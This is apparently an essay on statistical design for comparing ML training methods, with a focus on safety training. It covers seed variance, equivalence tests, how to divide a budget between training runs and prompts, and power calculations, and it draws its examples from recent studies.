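In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a "refusal circuit", a small set of neurons that produces refusals in a language model. They then compared safety training restricted to that circuit with safety training restricted to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. They trained four seeds per condition and measured compliance on 159 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark.

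Their published intervals come from a bootstrap over prompts. The last column adds Welch intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Model | Circuit, mean ± standard deviation | Random neurons, mean ± standard deviation | Circuit's advantage, prompts resampled | Circuit's advantage, Welch interval from runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% ± 3.3 | 20.3% ± 6.0 | 11.5 to 18.6 points | 5.8 to 23.8 points |
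| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.3% ± 5.5 | 19.8% ± 3.4 | 4.7 to 12.4 points | 0.2 to 16.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% ± 2.4 | 12.6% ± 7.0 | 3.8 to 10.9 points | −3.4 to 17.8 points |

The bootstrap supports the claim that these particular circuit-trained models comply less often than these particular random-neuron models on prompts of this kind, but not the paper's stronger claim that the advantage persists across training seeds. The run-level evidence for the stronger claim is good for Llama, borderline for Qwen and inconclusive for Mistral. Only the Llama result would remain significant after correcting for three comparisons.

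For Llama, Yu and colleagues also report 18 runs with random neurons. The four circuit runs each complied with at most 8.8 per cent of requests, and the 18 random-neuron runs with at least 11.3 per cent. If the labels were exchangeable, the four circuit runs would have the four lowest compliance rates in only one of 7,315 arrangements. This is much stronger evidence of a difference between the two training procedures than the prompt bootstrap provides, although it covers only one model and one set of prompts.

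Neither result shows what caused the difference. For a Llama circuit run, the paper lists a larger batch size and a different rule for choosing the checkpoint. If the random-neuron runs did not share these settings, the settings could explain part of the gap. The four circuit runs also appear to use a single extracted circuit. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues extracted circuits independently from one checkpoint and found that they overlapped by only 26 per cent, so repeating the extraction might change the results more than changing the training seed does.

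### Comparing a method with itself

Researchers can check an analysis by applying it where the true difference is zero. With ten runs of method A, they can repeatedly draw two separate groups of three and test one group against the other. About 5 per cent of the tests should be significant. A bootstrap over prompts would fail this check. Because the draws reuse the same ten runs, they give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

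A check that takes less compute is to compare a finished model with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took two independent samples of answers from one unchanged model and confirmed that the measured difference was close to zero. Most questions came in six paraphrases, and Kaplan resampled the paraphrases of each question as a group.

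In the example, two sets of 400 answers from one checkpoint could easily differ by 5.5 points through sampling alone. A much larger gap would suggest a fault, such as a judge that changed between batches. This check can reveal problems with the answers or the judge, but not with the training runs.

### Showing that two methods are equally safe

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally safe, since the study may have had too few runs to detect a real difference. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the methods differ by enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. The researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then test whether they can rule out that A is worse than B by $\delta$ or more, and do the same for B. If each test uses the 5 per cent level, both succeed exactly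 when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

With three runs per method, the example's 90 per cent interval extends 6.4 points either side. For a margin of five points, a typical study would therefore fail to show equivalence even if it observed a difference of exactly zero. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n\geq\frac{2\tau^2\left(z_{0.95}+z_{(1+\pi)/2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

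Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between run scores, $\pi$ is the desired probability of success when the methods are truly equal, and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. For small studies, the corresponding t value replaces $z$. In the example, $\tau$ is about 3.7 points, so an 80 per cent chance of success requires 11 runs per method with a five-point margin and 27 with a three-point margin. The result would apply only to these 400 prompts.

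Knopov and Shvai developed the formula after Knopov had compared two training methods, with two runs each, in an earlier study. The methods' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed to show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the test had about a 3 per cent chance of success and that 12 runs per method were needed. The figure of 12 is a guess because it relies on a variance estimated from four runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in that variance, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542 per method.

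## How should a fixed budget be divided among runs, prompts and answers?

Training more models and testing them on more prompts usually draw on the same budget. Once researchers know what each costs, they can use the variance formula for the difference between methods A and B to decide how to divide the budget.

Let $T$ be the cost of one training run, $q$ the cost of collecting and judging one answer, and $C$ the total budget. With $k$ runs per method and one answer to each of $n$ prompts, the study trains $2k$ models and spends $T+nq$ on each, so $C=2k(T+nq)$. The variance of the estimated difference is

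$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{a}{k}+\frac{b}{n}+\frac{c}{kn},\qquad a=2\sigma_u^2,\quad b=\sigma_d^2,\quad c=2(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)$$

Solving the budget equation for $k$ and substituting the result gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{2}{C}\left[aT+cq+aq\,n+\frac{cT+bC/2}{n}\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets don't depend on $n$. The third grows with $n$, because extra prompts take money away from training, while the fourth shrinks. A sum of the form $xn+y/n$ is lowest at $n=\sqrt{y/x}$, so the best number of prompts is

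$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{cT+bC/2}{aq}}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.0018, $b$ is 0.04 and $c$ is 0.365. Suppose a run costs 100 dollars, an answer costs one cent and the budget is 1,000 dollars. The formula then gives about 1,770 prompts and 4.2 runs per method. Rounding down to four runs leaves 58 dollars, enough to raise the number of prompts to 2,500.

| Runs per method | Prompts the rest of the money buys | Standard error, in points | Half-width of the 95% interval, in points |
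|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 4.3 | No estimate from the study itself |
| 2 | 15,000 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 6,667 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The half-widths use critical values from the t test on run averages, and these critical values fall quickly as runs are added. The formula for $n^*$ minimises only the standard error and does not account for this fall, so when it gives a number between two and three runs, three is usually the better choice.

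The division doesn't depend much on the run variance. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points instead of three, the best plan would have 3,540 prompts and 3.7 runs per method. At six points, it would have 890 prompts and 4.6 runs. The division changes completely only if runs hardly differ. With the 0.033 points that Jordan estimated for image classifiers, the best plan would train one model per method and spend the rest of the budget on prompts.

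If one method's scores vary much more across seeds than the other's, it should get more of the runs. When a run of either method uses the same amount of the budget, the best split makes each method's number of runs proportional to its standard deviation. With the standard deviations that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured on OLMo, five runs each of DPO and GRPO would give a standard error of 2.9 points from seed variation in the difference between the methods, while two runs of DPO and eight of GRPO would give 2.4.

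The same budget has to pay for tuning. In the example, ten tuning runs for each method would cost 2,000 dollars, twice the total budget. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of learning algorithms for control tasks, found that a search often finds strong settings well before it gives a stable ranking of the algorithms. It also warns that extra seeds cannot make up for a search that explored too few settings.

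### When training is very expensive or very cheap

If a run cost 10,000 dollars and the budget were 100,000, the formula would give 17,700 prompts and 4.9 runs per method. Making each run a hundred times more expensive raises the best number of prompts only tenfold, because that number grows with the square root of the cost of a run. Few tests contain 17,700 unrelated prompts, but using fewer does little harm. With four runs per method, cutting the number of prompts from 17,700 to 1,770 raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 2.3.

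When models are small, testing can cost more than training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether models pick up traits from data that another model generated. It covered about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in roughly 518 hours of processor time, or 28 minutes each, including data generation and testing. If such a run cost 50 cents, the best use of a 1,000-dollar budget would be about 45 runs per method and 1,060 prompts, and testing a model would cost about twenty times as much as training it. The study used five seeds per condition, but all five trained on the same generated dataset, so the spread across seeds doesn't include variation from generating the data.

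### When to buy a second answer

If new prompts use none of the budget, adding a new prompt is always better than sampling a second answer to an old one. A new prompt averages out the randomness in individual answers just as well, and it also averages out differences between prompts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that, for a fixed number of human ratings, one rating on each of $n$ documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$.

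A second answer can pay when prompts cost money to write and check. Let $w$ be the cost of one new prompt, which all $2k$ models then answer. For a given number of runs, two answers per prompt beat one if

$$w>2kq\,\frac{k\sigma_d^2+2\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

With four runs per method and the example's variances, the threshold is about ten cents, so anyone who pays experts to write prompts should collect several answers to each. (The gains from averaging answers are larger still in a comparison of two checkpoints.)

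The other reason to buy several answers per prompt is a shortage of prompts. With four runs per method and only the original 400 prompts, one answer per prompt gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The money left after training would buy six answers per prompt, which would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. Writing new prompts only helps if they test the same thing as the old ones. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025), which analyzes a similar trade-off between recruiting more people and asking each of them more questions, stresses that the value of extra questions depends on their validity and reliability.

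### How many runs does a study need?

A well-divided budget can still be too small. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a study has a good chance of detecting, usually 80 per cent. In a large study it is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the power. With only four runs per method the multiplier rises to about 3.4, so the minimum detectable difference for the best 1,000-dollar plan is 7.5 points. If A were five points safer, the study would miss that difference slightly more often than not. Detecting five points with 80 per cent power would take about eight runs per method and 2,000 dollars.

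Turning the calculation round gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference $\Delta$:

$$k\approx\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\tau^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between the scores of runs of one method, $\alpha$ the significance level and $1-\beta$ the power. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to his own experiments, where $\tau$ was about five points. Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the number. Verma reports that training with weights stored in four bits had about a third of the usual spread, which cut one requirement from 56 runs to about seven.

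For a claim about two finished checkpoints, the same reasoning gives a number of prompts. Kotawala writes it as

$$N^*=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired difference on one prompt and $\delta$ the difference to detect. In the example $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.405, so detecting three points takes about 3,500 prompts.

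Kotawala also describes the mistake of taking the number of prompts per group that several common calculators give for an unpaired comparison and multiplying it by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, this gives 515 prompts when the correct number is 1,028. The calculators' figures are correct for unpaired comparisons, but each covers only one group's variance, while a difference contains the variance of both.

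### What a pilot can and cannot estimate

Researchers can estimate the variances in all these formulas from a pilot. Two answers per prompt are enough to measure answer noise. For scores of 0 or 1, $\sigma_e^2$ is half the share of prompts on which the two answers get different scores, so 32 per cent disagreement gives the example's 0.16. A few hundred prompts are enough to estimate this fairly well. The run variance is harder to estimate because each run contributes only one value.

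With three runs, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. With ten runs, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, which would exceed the whole budget in the example.

The Greek fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, from August 2026, are an example. The three scores ranged over 7.7 points and had a standard deviation of 4.4. The largest effect the team had measured in other experiments was 6.3 points. Detecting an effect of that size with 90 per cent power would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than the team's budget allowed.

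The 95 per cent interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the required number of runs, estimated at 11, could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. The study also measured the standard deviation on only one configuration of one model, then applied it to other models and training recipes without measuring theirs. Still, the check required few resources and, by the team's account, invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

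Two of the three scores were almost equal and the third was far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than normally distributed variation. If one run in three fails in this way, all three runs will succeed about 30 per cent of the time, and the researchers will then believe that the method hardly varies. The formula for the number of runs assumes normally distributed scores, so it does not account for this risk.

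One accuracy effect did survive. The study had trained 15 models with different data and recipes, and some recipes included a second phase of training on examples without reasoning. Models with and without that phase differed by 6.9 points (permutation test, p = 0.0008). Researchers who need many variants anyway can plan how to combine the choices so that every run helps to estimate several effects. Each comparison is fair only if the models' other differences are balanced between the two groups.

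A spread measured in one setting may not apply in another. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured how unequally its errors fell on different demographic groups. They calculated that detecting a given difference in the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates would take five seeds when training on 460 hours of speech, but only one when training on 960 hours of more varied speech. They call such figures "accurate only to an order of magnitude" and advise measuring the spread again in each setting.

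Using less training data to make a pilot cheaper can also lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the spread in results, and they can't assume which. In Ginjala's study, the spread on the main measure of inequality was 1.37 times as large with 460 hours of training data as with 100. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which trained a small classifier on labels from a language model, the spread shrank as the data increased. Two seeds had a standard deviation of 1.59 points with a fifth of the data and 0.73 with half, and four seeds with all of it scored between 86.8 and 86.9 per cent.

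### Pilots for prompts, wordings and judges

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same kind of planning to the test itself. It splits *total evaluation error* into parts for the test items, the wording of instructions, the temperature, the judge model and repeated answers. A projection formula then divides each part by the number of items, wordings or judges in a proposed design, as the formula for A and B divides the variances by $k$ and $n$.

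In two applications, to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety application, three judges rated each of 141 answers from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and disagreement between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. At equal cost, using fewer items and more judges would cut it by only 9 per cent.

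These figures describe the error in an average safety score. The part from a judge's general strictness cancels out in a comparison of A and B. The decomposition also has no term for training runs, because Messing tested finished models.

He tried the planning method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and estimated each model's accuracy from a limited number of calls. From a pilot on 30 questions, he projected that the best plan was to add new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then add new wordings of the instructions. At larger budgets, this plan had roughly half the error of asking each question once in a single wording. The gain appeared only after the questions ran out, because until then both plans used additional calls for new questions. Asking every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned design across all budgets.

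### When only one run is affordable

If a run costs 400 dollars and the budget is 1,000, the formula gives 1.2 runs per method. Researchers can train one model with each method and spend the remaining 200 dollars on 10,000 prompts. The standard error is 0.6 points for the difference between the two checkpoints and 4.3 points for the difference between the methods. With only one run per method, researchers cannot estimate the larger figure from the study's own data.

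Verma argues that one seed is enough for some quantities. He measured the share of drafted words that the main model accepted in EAGLE-3, a technique that speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft several words at a time. This share varied little between prompts and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, so he estimated the uncertainty at about two points without running a second seed.

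I think the argument is sound for a measurement like this, because the claim is about how existing models behave and the prompts sample that behaviour. It does not extend to training, where a lucky run shifts the scores on all prompts together. Verma himself does not apply it to two-point training gains or to any claim that a method is stable. He also had to retract his own single-seed finding that training with four-bit weights was as good as training with sixteen-bit weights.

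A single run is easier to defend when the effect is very large. In the Greek study, the base models never reasoned in Greek when asked a Greek question, whereas every fine-tuned model did so at least 97 per cent of the time. All three seeds of the repeated configuration produced this result, so any one of them would have led to the same conclusion about language. Their median reasoning length also varied little, from 132 to 152 words.

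But researchers with one run can't tell which of their measurements are stable. In those same three runs, the share of answers without the requested final line varied widely. Ginjala and colleagues found an even sharper contrast across six seeds. The error rate varied by 0.04 points on speech like the training data and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed that did best on the familiar speech did worst on Common Voice. A steady validation score is therefore weak evidence of safety on unusual prompts. A bigger test would not have helped either, since the spread between seeds barely changed when Ginjala and colleagues nearly quadrupled their set of accented speech.

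There are several ways to make the best of a small number of runs.

Researchers can estimate the spread of a large model's results by training a smaller model ten times with each method and using its standard deviation. This assumes that the spread doesn't change with model size, which may not be true. In Ginjala's study, six runs of a two-billion-parameter model spanned 8.57 points on Common Voice, and three runs of an eight-billion-parameter model spanned 2.66. Allowing for the different numbers of runs, the smaller model's standard deviation was about twice as large. Using it for the larger model would have been cautious here, but three runs are weak evidence of a pattern. Africa and Mani's 70-billion-parameter models had one seed each, so they can't show how much results vary between seeds at that size.

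*The last checkpoints of one run can show which benchmarks are noisy.* *Signal and Noise* trained twenty models with one billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. This can help researchers avoid noisy benchmarks before they spend money on training. It doesn't give them the standard error, because variation between runs can be several times as large as variation between checkpoints even when the two are strongly correlated. Verma also rejects using variation between checkpoints to calculate the number of seeds.

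Researchers can repeat only part of a study with several seeds. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) compared many ways of dividing training data between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Running several seeds for every combination was impractical, so it repeated a subset with three seeds and found the performance curves generally stable. Researchers should choose the subset before they see the results, and include the comparison their main conclusion depends on.

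*Branching from a shared stage.* Suppose 90 of the 100 dollars per run pay for a first stage that A and B have in common. Training that stage once and repeating only the last stage would allow 16 runs per method on 1,770 prompts, rather than four runs, for the same 1,000 dollars. The result would hold only for that first-stage checkpoint, and if A suits it better than B does, all 32 models will share the error. Ginjala and colleagues accepted a similar limit. They started every run from the same released weights because training the corresponding part from scratch had failed on their data, and they restrict their claim to adapting an existing model.

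With one run per method, researchers can still make the narrower claim about the checkpoints and report its 0.6-point standard error.
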